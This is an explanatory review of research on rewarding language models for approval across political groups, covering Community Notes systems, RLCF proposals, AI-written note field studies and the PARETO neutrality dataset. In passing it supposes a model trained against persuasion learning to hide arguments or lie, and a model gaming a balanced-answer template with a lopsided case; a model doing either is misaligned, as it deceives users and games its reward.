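### No training run with real political or moral camps

A search of research preprints up to October 2026 found no language model trained with the lowest approval among real political or moral groups as its reward. Companies may have done this privately or described it elsewhere.

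The closest political example is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). In part of the training, a language model rates each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), using topic-specific descriptions of both ends of the scale. Answers rated 3 receive the highest reward. The judge also scores helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer gets no reward however balanced it is, which discourages the model from dodging the question. The paper reports that the trained model was more consistent than every frontier model it tested. But the reward relies on a language model's judgment of balance, and an answer halfway between two positions may satisfy neither side.

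Blair and Larson did use real moral disagreement. They tested whether a language model could use 42 people's written opinions on abortion to predict how each person had rated five statements. Such predictions could serve as the reward in training, but Blair and Larson used them only to guide the piece-by-piece writing described earlier, without changing the model.

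## Language models writing Community Notes: reranking, a training proposal and field results

A developer who wants to train a language model on cross-group approval needs a large record of who approved of what, and some estimate of each person's viewpoint. Community Notes provides both, because X publishes the ratings and its algorithm estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint. Researchers have used this data to choose the best of many machine-written notes, and have proposed using it to train the model that writes them. X now also accepts notes from language models, so thousands of its regular raters have judged machine-written text.

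### Supernotes: a simulated jury chooses among 100 drafts

On about 91% of posts with proposed notes, no note won enough support to appear. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, suggest that some of these notes were one-sided and that others gave only part of the context. In their example, an account announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One contributor wrote that he lacked the authority, another that he was "not going to do it", and a third that his administration planned to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote, a machine-written replacement for all three, combined the first and third points in neutral language.

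The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 100 candidate notes for each post. They did not train the model, but prompted it to maximise consensus among raters with diverse opinions, and varied which existing notes it saw and in what order. They then scored the candidates with a separate predictor they had trained on past ratings.

The predictor takes 1,026 numbers as input: 512 from an embedding of the post, 512 from an embedding of the candidate note, and the rater's intercept (leniency) and factor (position on one scale) from the Community Notes algorithm. It outputs the probability that the rater would choose each of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful". De and colleagues sorted 2.1 million ratings by date, trained the predictor on the earliest 80% and tested it on the latest 10%. It reached an AUC of 0.85, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking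 gets 1. Two raters with the same intercept and factor get the same prediction for a given post and note, however much they differ in other ways.

To score a candidate, the system draws a random jury from all Community Notes raters and predicts how likely each juror is to give each possible rating. It then draws one rating per juror from those probabilities and finds the note intercept and factor that best fit the ratings, keeping the jurors' own parameters fixed. This is the line-fitting calculation from the section on Community Notes, applied to simulated ratings.

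The researchers draw each juror's rating at random because always taking the likeliest rating biases the score. If every juror has a 60% chance of choosing "helpful", taking the likeliest ratings produces a unanimous jury and a score of about 0.6, the highest this method can give. With random draws, about four in ten jurors don't choose "helpful". When the researchers compared predicted scores with notes' actual scores, random draws reduced the average error from 0.16 to 0.09. A developer could instead enter each juror's expected rating. The fitted intercept is a weighted sum of the ratings, so this gives the average score that random draws would produce, without the random variation. That would help here, because the highest of 100 scores may be partly due to chance.

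The system also removed candidates that were argumentative or speculative, that added new links, or that ran over 280 characters. It kept the remaining candidate with the highest intercept. De and colleagues preferred the intercept to the jury's mean rating partly because it is usually lower, which lets fewer bad notes through, and partly because it let them use X's existing threshold of 0.40.

Errors in individual predictions could add up across a jury, so the researchers also tested whole juries on notes that people had written. The jury picked the note with the highest actual score among those proposed for a post 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for guessing. It succeeded 76% of the time with two notes and 49% with more than three.

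In the test with people, the researchers compared the Supernote with the highest-scoring existing note on 100 posts where no existing note had yet succeeded. Forty-two Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, each judged 12 posts without knowing which note was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 71% to 79%). On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated its helpfulness 0.76 on average, against 0.58 for the existing note. The researchers included a post only if the Supernote's predicted score was above 0.40 and above the existing note's, so the result applies to posts where the Supernote was predicted to do well.

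Those figures pool the two sides. The study's best measure of cross-group approval is the note intercept, calculated from the participants' own ratings. To place each participant on the viewpoint scale, the researchers also had everyone rate ten polarising notes. Supernotes had an average intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. By this measure the Supernotes had broader appeal, but on average they fell short of the 0.40 threshold that the system had predicted they would pass.

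Part of the shortfall probably comes from overestimation caused by picking the highest of many predicted scores, as in DeepMind's system. But each Supernote had only about five ratings, so the algorithm's penalty on intercepts may also have lowered the measured scores. The study can't separate the two explanations.

In a second experiment, 20 participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same drafting step and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (57% to 66%). Scoring and filtering therefore helped, but much of the advantage over existing notes probably came from merging those notes. The experiment also doesn't show that accounting for viewpoint helped. The jury's plain average might have picked equally good drafts, as a plain average did in DeepMind's experiment with consensus statements.

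### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

In June 2025, several of the Supernotes researchers proposed training the language models that write notes. Their paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), describes a system in which people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. The ratings determine which notes X shows and also serve as training data for the models. The paper calls this training reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

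The reward would come from a model that predicts how various types of user would rate a draft. The developer would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, and training would make drafts with a high expected intercept more likely. For example, two types of user with average leniency might sit at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale. If the first type has a 70% chance of rating a draft helpful and a 20% chance of rating it somewhat helpful, and the chances for the second type are 50% and 20%, their expected ratings are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.70. Subtracting 0.17 for the global mean and 0.17 for leniency leaves an expected intercept of 0.36, ignoring penalties.

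The intercept has the same weakness as a reward here. If a revision raised the first type's expected rating to 1.0 and lowered the second's to 0.5, the reward would rise from 0.36 to 0.41, even though the less satisfied side would like the draft less.

A simpler design would train a model to predict the final intercept from the text, as Selvam and colleagues did with moderate accuracy. Li and colleagues call their version "more sophisticated" and want to use the varied judgements of the whole community, whereas ordinary RLHF often relies on pairwise choices from a small group of raters. They don't spell out the case against direct prediction, but one good reason to avoid it is that a note's recorded intercept depends partly on how many people rated it, so the model would partly learn which notes attract attention. A simulated jury can avoid this problem because it can be the same size for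 every note.

Separate predictions also show the developer which side is likely to object. The developer could replace the intercept with the minimum without retraining the reward model. In the example above, the minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so training would no longer reward that revision. Training on the product would still reward it slightly, because the product rises from 0.48 to 0.50. But simulated raters share their errors. If the reward model overestimates how much right-leaning people like a certain phrase, every right-leaning juror will be too favourable, and a larger jury won't cancel the error.

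Li and colleagues expected that a model trained only on the predicted score would end up writing safe, uniform notes. They suggested extra reward for notes with a novel style or a different approach to framing or research, and thought the model could learn some of this from human writers. They gave no formula. A bonus added to every draft could let a strange note outscore a helpful one, so it might be better to give it only to drafts whose expected intercept is already above the display threshold. The bonus would still not make notes more accurate, and Li and colleagues list inaccuracy as a separate risk.

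### Whether anyone has trained a model this way

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, also use the name reinforcement learning from community feedback, but for a different method in which the community is scientists and the feedback is citations. They trained one model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. They then trained a second model to propose research ideas, and rewarded each idea by how often the first model preferred it to the second model's other ideas. The method has no rater groups or approval term. A paper can have more citations than its match because one large school of researchers cites it heavily, so the method is closer to pooled approval.

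X is the most likely place to find the original proposal in use. It has accepted notes from outside developers' AI writers since September 2025, and it runs its own, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, describe this writer in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It drafts notes with Grok 4.20, a general model from X's parent company, and CN Grok, a version with further training "based on Community Notes data" to improve its research, judgement and presentation.

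That description could cover RLCF, but it also fits simpler methods, such as training the model to imitate notes that raters found helpful. CN Grok is therefore a possible but unconfirmed case of RLCF. A search up to October 2026 found no other candidate. X's terms may have discouraged outsiders from trying, because they forbid using X's content or its developer interface to train a foundation model.

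The Community Writer's use of reranking is clearer. Each of the two models writes up to three drafts, and a small language model called ClaimOpinion picks the best of each set. X fine-tuned ClaimOpinion on raters' tags and on whether notes ended up with helpful status, so it predicts the outcome directly, without simulating raters. Li and colleagues wanted to improve on this kind of direct prediction.

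In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. X reported these figures, which reflect much more than the quality of the writing. One model chooses posts that are likely to get a helpful note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes whose early ratings look poor. Measuring what CN Grok's training contributed would require comparing its notes with Grok 4.20's on the same posts.

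X's rules for AI writers also give every developer a reason to seek cross-group approval. A new writer has to pass checks on its 50 most recent notes for working links, abuse and ClaimOpinion scores. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes except undecided ones with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A developer who keeps changing prompts and filters to raise this rate is optimizing for measured approval, even without training a model.

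### Notes from a prompted model

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X, with instructions to include sources from the left, centre and right. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one, with instructions to aim for approval from people with different viewpoints. Automatic checks, including ClaimOpinion, removed weak notes before submission. The researchers refined this process by hand for about a month and did not train the models on ratings, so any cross-group approval came from the prompts, the search and the filters.

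The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and together the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X labels notes from AI writers, so raters could tell which notes were AI-written. Li and Bakker grouped the raters by each rater's factor in the Community Notes model, putting those below −0.15 on the left and those above 0.15 on the right. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful".

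| Rater group | Helpful: model's notes | Helpful: people's notes | Not helpful: model's notes | Not helpful: people's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The model's notes had higher approval rates than human-written notes in all three groups. The lowest group approval rate was 73.1% for the model's notes and 67.5% for human-written notes. But the model's gains were uneven, as the left and right groups differed by about 6 points on its notes and by less than 1 point on human-written notes.

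Li and Bakker also fitted a regression that allows for some notes being better than others and some raters being more lenient. On the 0 to 1 rating scale, it estimates the model's advantage with a rater whose factor is f as

0.104 − 0.087 · f − 0.190 · f²

The advantage is 0.104 for a rater at the centre and 0.100 for one at −0.5, but only 0.013 for one at +0.5. It reaches zero at about +0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left. The researchers chose the curve's shape in advance, so the exact crossing points mean little. But a version with three groups instead of the curve gives similar results, with advantages of 0.095 on the left, 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.012 on the right.

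The table counts every note equally, whereas notes with many ratings have more influence on the regression. This may be why the model's advantage among right-leaning raters is about 6 points in the table and about 1 point in the regression. The study is good evidence that left-leaning and neutral raters preferred the model's notes. It is better evidence that right-leaning raters liked the model's notes about as much as people's notes than that they preferred them.

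About half of the posts had no human note, which could have distorted the comparison if those posts were easier to write about. When Li and Bakker used only the 814 posts with both kinds of note, the advantage at the centre fell slightly, from 0.104 to 0.096. Adjusting for when people gave their ratings made almost no difference. Adjusting for length, number of links, reading level and tone reduced it to 0.088.

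The advantage looks smaller in direct comparisons. Raters who saw both kinds of note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time and preferred the model's note in 54.4% of the remaining cases. The researchers also recalculated the intercepts using only raters who had rated every note on a post, which gave averages of 0.21 for the model's notes and 0.18 for human notes. On X's own scores, with every post counted equally, the model's note scored higher than the human one in 46.4% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 43% to 50%).

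The advantage also varied by subject. At the centre of the scale it was 0.170 for health and medicine, 0.113 for politics and elections, and 0.074 for international conflicts. For posts about AI-generated images and videos it was too small to distinguish from zero. The model seems to do best where good sources are easy to find. This is encouraging for questions of fact but provides little evidence about disputes over values.

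X showed a smaller share of the model's notes than of people's. The main reason seems to be that the model's notes tended to come later. An AI writer can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median model note had 22. The difference in the share shown nearly disappears when the comparison accounts for this.

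| Notes compared | Model's notes shown | People's notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| On the same post, within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, although it covers only 405 notes. Selecting notes by number of ratings is less reliable, because a note can attract more ratings once X shows it. Even on the favourable reading, better average ratings did not get more of the model's notes shown. They did lead to fewer clear failures, since 1.1% of the model's notes received the status "not helpful", compared with 4.1% of people's.

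Raters can give reasons for their ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, they credited the model's notes with good sources more often (58% against 51%). In unfavourable ratings, they less often called the model's notes argumentative or biased (15% against 22%), but more often said that the post didn't need a note (37% against 26%). Li and Bakker found that the model often took jokes or opinions literally. Unfavourable ratings called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). The higher approval seems to come more from neutral wording and better sources than from greater accuracy.

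### Revising notes after feedback

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to feedback. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok writes a note, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. X treats each version as a new note with its own ratings. Once a version has at least five, the algorithm calculates its intercept. The system readily replaces a version with a poor score but rarely replaces one with a good score. Grok reads the feedback before writing the next version, but this process does not retrain the model.

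De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, collected every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026 (19,146 versions on 10,600 posts), along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The people giving feedback had rated far more notes and were more politically polarised than typical raters, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes.

About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. The system seems to have favoured suggestions that were easy to check or carry out. It adopted 38% of those about sources and 31% of those about wording, but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. This probably helps keep notes neutral, but it also means that a group whose objection is about values has little influence on the text, except through its ratings.

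Final versions had significantly higher intercepts than first versions, although scores often fell and rose again along the way. De, Slaughter and colleagues take this as evidence that human feedback improves notes, but some improvement would be likely even if the feedback did nothing. Suppose a note that deserves a score of 0.25 gets 0.10 because its first few raters happen to dislike it. The system is then likely to replace it, and the new version will probably score higher even if the wording is no better. Versions with low scores gained the most from revision. The researchers attribute this to low-scoring versions having more room to improve, but luck would produce the same pattern. They also compared each note's best version with its first, but the best version can never score lower than the first.

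Only 41% of the people who rated the first version of a note also rated the second, so a higher score may partly reflect a change in raters. A better test would have the same people rate both versions, or would collect new ratings for unrevised notes.

The researchers' analysis of which suggestions helped is more informative because it adjusts for the score before revision. Among 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, those that used a challenge to a claim raised the score by about 0.085 more than those that did not, and those that used formatting or wording suggestions raised it by about 0.081 more. These are large effects for a score with a threshold of 0.40, although the sample is small and contributors chose which notes to comment on. Revisions that used a suggestion from someone far to the left or right gained 0.034 less. Raters at either end of the scale may therefore be more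 useful for showing whether a note has cross-group approval than for rewriting it.

X showed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1% of notes from AI writers and 9.0% of notes from people over the same period. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, at most about 3% of the posts ever displayed a Collaborative Note. This is probably partly because the notes got few ratings. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for notes from AI writers and 23 for notes from people. The posts may also have been harder cases or less visible, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed note.

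The choice of posts probably also explains why AI writers do better than people in these figures but not in Li and Bakker's. The 9.0% covers human notes on all kinds of posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, and can skip those where the evidence is poor. When Li and Bakker looked only at posts their model chose to write about, X showed 18.0% of the human notes, about twice the general rate.

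## PARETO: human approval of chatbot answers on both sides of twenty political issues

PARETO is a dataset of how people on both sides of twenty political issues, like abortion and gun control, rated chatbot answers about them. Its creators built it to test a definition of political neutrality called maximum equal approval, and did not train a model on it.

### Stray's proposal

Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a default for how chatbots answer controversial questions. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who approve should be the same on each side. Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, took the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors look for wording that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their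 views. The parties don't have to agree with one another or prefer the text to one that takes their side.

He rejected the simpler rule that a chatbot should never change anyone's political views. A developer could train for that by penalising every shift in how people say they will vote, but the model might then learn to hide good arguments or lie whenever the truth would change someone's mind. Maximum equal approval allows an answer to persuade people as long as both sides consider it fair.

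A survey can show which of several answers comes closest to this standard. Stray also expected that, with enough data, a model could predict how each side would judge a new answer, and that developers could use the predictions as they use a reward model in RLHF. His research plan, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), put building such a system first. The team would write many answers to about 20 questions, survey people on each side, and use the results to calibrate a language model that generates the best answer. They would then use another language model or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to judge how close the model's output came to the best answer in the survey. Closeness is a risky substitute for approval, because replacing "fetus" with "unborn child" could lose one side's approval while barely changing the meaning.

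### The definition

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer has higher approval on one side and at least as much on the other. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance f:

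y* = argmin f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), over answers y on the frontier

The paper's three options for f are the difference, |s₁ − s₂|; the ratio, |log(s₁ / s₂)|; and −min(s₁, s₂), which selects the answer with the highest minimum, as Remesh does.

In theory the choice makes no difference if an answer on the frontier has the same approval, c, on both sides. The difference between its two scores is zero and so is the log of their ratio, and neither can go lower. Any frontier answer with different scores must fall below c on one side, or it would have displaced the first answer, so its minimum is lower. An answer with equal approval exists if the frontier has no gaps and some answers favour each side. Stray and colleagues think this is roughly true, because small changes of wording can shift approval slightly either way.

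A survey covers only a few answers, so it may include none with equal approval. The three functions can then disagree, as in this invented example with two answers:

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Difference | Ratio of higher to lower | Lowest side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| W | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

Both answers are on the frontier, because V is one point ahead on side 2. Selecting by the difference gives V, while selecting by the ratio or the minimum gives W. W is clearly the better answer, since choosing V loses 45 points on side 1 to gain that one point.

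The difference would also be a poor training reward. Without the restriction to the frontier, an answer that both sides rate 0.10 gets a perfect score, and developers can't apply that restriction during training because they don't yet know where the frontier is. The minimum gives any answer that both sides dislike a low score, wherever the frontier lies.

### How the study worked

The researchers picked 20 disputes over values and policy, such as the death penalty, school vouchers and deportation. For each, they used a question that established polls had asked in similar words. On gun control, for example, participants chose between stricter measures and protecting broad Second Amendment rights. That choice determined their side for gun control only, so the same person could be on the liberal side of gun control and the conservative side of taxes.

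The 200 prompts came almost entirely from Reddit. Each issue had ten, of which two were neutral and eight leaned mildly or strongly towards one side or the other. One of the mildly leaning prompts was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" The researchers edited the posts lightly and sometimes turned a comment into a question.

Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and then, in a separate step, combined the two into a balanced answer. The prompt for that step asked for a short opening, two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, and a closing that named the trade-offs without choosing between them. For half the questions on each issue, the "for" side came first.

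The 7,434 participants were Americans recruited online, 45% of them conservative, 40% liberal and 15% moderate. Each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale, for a total of 208,152 ratings (7,434 × 4 × 7).

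Participants gave 29,736 reviews, which is only about 19 for each of the 1,600 texts and perhaps nine from each side. The researchers therefore pooled the ten prompts on each issue, which gives about 186 reviews for each type of answer. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 and the sides are equal in size, each side's average has a standard error of about three points. Gaps of a few points on a single issue could easily be due to chance, but the averages over all 20 issues are much more precise.

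### What both sides approved of

The table averages approval over the 20 issues. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to people's side on each issue, not their party. The last two columns give the percentage of issues on which each type of answer was on the frontier and the percentage on which it was the maximum equal approval answer among the eight.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower side on each issue, averaged | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
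|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 70% | 0% |

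Being on the frontier is a weak requirement, because an answer with the highest approval on one side meets it however much the other side dislikes it. This is why the one-sided answers were on the frontier so often.

The balanced answer won 12 of the 20 issues whether the researchers measured imbalance by the difference, the ratio or the minimum. Using the minimum only moved a small share of the remaining issues from Gemini to Claude. The choice of function hardly mattered here, mostly because the balanced answers were so close to equal approval.

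On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 on both sides. The scores are average ratings that count "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so a side can score 0.60 when only 40% of its members agree and the rest are neutral.

Pooling the prompts also makes 0.60 easier to reach, for the same reason as in MaxMin-RLHF. Based on the table, a model that gave liberal answers to half of an issue's prompts and conservative answers to the other half would score about 0.61 on both sides. The balanced answers are better evidence because each one presents both sides and their average approval is well above 0.61.

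People approved of balanced answers only a little less than answers that took their side. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, about 8% for each. It fell much more on some issues, by 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 may also have made a weaker case for the side whose approval fell more, a possibility the paper raises elsewhere. Agreement that the answer was fair, which is closer to what Stray first proposed to ask, fell by no more than 2% on average, so people can evidently find an answer fair while liking it less.

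Selecting for average approval would also have favored the balanced answers over the one-sided ones, unless more than about 78% of the raters were on one side. The study shows that an answer can do well with both sides, but it gives little evidence that selecting for average approval would have led to a worse answer. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices might still rank a one-sided answer first if a bare majority slightly preferred it. PARETO can't test this because nobody rated two answers to the same question.

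### Default answers and charged questions

Four of the five default answers had higher approval on the liberal side, with the widest gap, 12 points, for GPT. Conservatives approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did, so a general distrust of AI among conservatives probably doesn't explain the gap. But on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most of the defaults had higher approval on the conservative side.

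On average, Grok looks nearly as even as the balanced answers, but its lean changed from issue to issue. It was more popular with the liberal side on abortion and a universal basic income, and with the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The average of the lower scores in the table implies a typical gap between the sides of about nine points per issue for Grok, compared with about three for the balanced answers.

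Newer models may lean differently. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, language model graders found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, but only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments properly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more balanced. These figures can't be compared with PARETO's because they describe how the graders judged the text, not whether conservatives approved of it.

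Approval was significantly lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged, especially for the default answers. A developer who tests a model only on neutrally worded survey questions will therefore probably overestimate how much real users approve of its answers. Participants were also reading someone else's question, and a person who has just typed an angry question about immigration may have less patience with the other side's case.

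### Sides that change with the issue

Defining the sides separately for each issue largely answers Blair and colleagues' objection to using a single set of groups. PARETO offers some evidence that this is worthwhile. Stray and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on participants' positions, as Polis does with votes. The first component was the divide between liberals and conservatives, but the second explained almost as much of the variation. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the first component.

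Most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. This is weaker evidence against a consistent left-right divide than it may seem, because someone who takes the liberal side on 80% of all issues would still give a mixed set of four answers about 59% of the time. When the researchers ordered positions from left to right, positions on different issues were positively correlated. The usual political divide is therefore real, but a developer who relied on it alone would misjudge many people's positions on particular issues.

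Age, sex, ethnicity and employment had little effect on approval in the researchers' regression, but demographic groups may still disagree about these answers. The regression estimated whether each group was more approving overall, so a group that liked liberal answers more and conservative answers less would show no effect.

To group raters by position, a developer needs to know which issue a question concerns and where each rater stands on it. That is manageable for 20 issues chosen in advance, but a chatbot also gets questions about local planning disputes and foreign elections, for which nobody has written a polling question.

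### What PARETO could train

Stray and colleagues used measured approval to compare existing answers. They didn't fit a reward model, rerank new answers by predicted approval or train a language model. The balanced answers came from a prompt, and the study doesn't show that optimizing for approval would produce better ones. Better answers may well be possible, since average approval on either side rarely exceeded 0.70.

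A developer could make a first attempt at a reward model by using the data to predict how a person would rate an answer, given the question, the answer and the person's position on the issue. The reward would be the lower of the two sides' average predicted ratings. The ratings have a fixed meaning, so the developer could compare the two sides directly, unlike in MaxMin-RLHF. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated survey respondents, checked against the human ratings, to score new answers automatically.

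The main risk is that such a model would learn very little about fairness. The balanced answers all follow one template and present both sides at equal length. A reward model could predict high approval just by recognising the template, and a language model trained on it could then fill the template with a strong case for one side and a weak case for the other. PARETO has no deliberately lopsided answers of that kind from which a reward model could learn the difference. A developer would need to collect some and test the reward model's predictions on issues left out of training.

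Two existing datasets did not suit the study. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't rate a shared set of answers from which to calculate each side's approval rate. PRISM also doesn't record their positions on political issues. Community Alignment has no political prompts. Shared answers matter less for training a predictor, which can learn from one rating per answer, but a developer using PRISM would still have to guess which side each person was on.

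### False balance

The most familiar objection to balanced answers is that they make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) raise it in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* against answers that present all reasonable views. They add that information quality may differ between political sides, so a developer who insists on including both may have to include misinformation.

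Participants seldom complained of false balance. Only 4% of reviews of balanced answers were strongly negative, and a language model that sorted the written comments found an accusation of false balance in a tenth of those, or about 15 reviews out of 3,700. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Far more of the unhappy reviewers (45%) called the balanced answer one-sided. That fits the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. But the study left out purely factual disputes, where false balance does the most harm, so we can infer little about those from the low number of complaints.

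Stray and colleagues reply that a view held by enough people to cause a real controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to violence. To decide who counts as a side, they suggest a clustering method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group above a certain size. With three sides, a group would need a third of the population. Groups would qualify by size regardless of how good their arguments are, which is what critics of false balance object to.

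Stray discussed the shape of the earth in his original proposal. He thought hedging such a well-supported fact for everyone would be tiresome, but that a chatbot should include the best flat-earth arguments when the user believes them, in the hope that the user would find the case for a round earth more convincing. This is sensible advice for a conversation, but it departs from the formula because the right answer now depends on who is asking.

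### Questions of fact

The paper concedes that approval isn't the same as truth, but argues that the two sides check each other, because people will object to misleading arguments from their opponents and to weak arguments for their own side. It also argues that most political disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. It leaves the effects on accuracy and on people's beliefs to future work. The earlier research plan included factual questions and a test of whether people moved towards better-supported views, but the published study included neither.

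Approval from both sides only guards against a false claim when people on one side know it is false and mind that more than their opponents like hearing the claim. Suppose an answer that corrects a popular myth has approval of 0.80 on one side and 0.40 on the other, and a version without the correction has 0.60 and 0.55. The version without the correction scores better on both the difference between the sides and the minimum. Participants praised balanced answers less often than default ones for citing evidence (3% of favourable reviews against 10%) and for accuracy (13% against 24%). The word limit may explain some of this, since a balanced answer has to fit two cases into the space of one.

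*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* is therefore most convincing on questions such as whether to tax carbon, and much less convincing on whether the climate is warming. *AI's Political Architecture* argues that someone has to decide when neutrality matters and when the search for truth requires a model to take a stance. Maximum equal approval doesn't determine this, so a developer would need a separate standard for accuracy, applied before measuring approval.

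### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer can be truly neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to tolerance puts some values ahead of others. They recommend approximating neutrality, with options ranging from refusing to answer to offering the public a variety of openly biased models. The balanced answers in PARETO are an example of what they call reasonable pluralism, which means presenting all the reasonable views.

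Maximum equal approval avoids part of this argument because it depends on how people on each side react, which a survey can measure, rather than on finding a midpoint between two positions. It also rules out refusal as an easy way to be neutral if both sides find refusals unhelpful. But giving two sides equal weight is itself a value judgement. Stray and colleagues defend it by arguing that the purpose of neutrality is to keep a source of information that people on all sides trust. They accept that some AI systems should be advocates.

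Giving both sides equal weight is hardest to defend when one side has much more power, since it may preserve the existing order. The PARETO paper argues that the rule gives small groups more weight than their numbers alone would, that openly backing the weaker side would drive the stronger one away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The first argument helps only when the weaker side is also the smaller one. A large group of poorly paid workers, for example, gets no extra weight against a small group of employers.

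Fisher and colleagues also point out that a language model's answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer. PARETO has about nine ratings from each side per answer, which is too few to detect such bias well. A predictor of approval could help by scoring individual answers, if its errors were smaller than the bias being measured.

### Simulated raters

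Surveying thousands of people is expensive, and some developers ask language models to play the raters. One small project, by the developer willjgriff, in *LLM Pluralism Evaluation*, prompts a model to rate answers from 1 to 5 as a libertarian, a collectivist, a nationalist, a globalist, a technology optimist and a technology sceptic. The approval term is

score = mean − λ · standard deviation

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. With λ at 0.5, an answer that every persona rates 3 scores 3, and one that half of them rate 5 and half rate 1 scores only 2.

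Like the softened minimum that Konya and colleagues suggested, the formula can lower an answer's score when a persona rates the answer higher. Suppose one of six personas raises its rating from 4 to 5 while the other five stay at 2. With λ at 0.75, one of the values the project tried, the score falls from 1.77 to 1.66.

In a run with 36 prompts and six models, the scores were too close to separate the models, but the libertarian persona consistently gave low ratings and the globalist persona gave high ones. This pattern matches the liberal lean in PARETO, as does the finding that Grok took firm positions whose direction changed from question to question. The agreement is encouraging, but language models produced both the personas and the answers, and they may share some biases.

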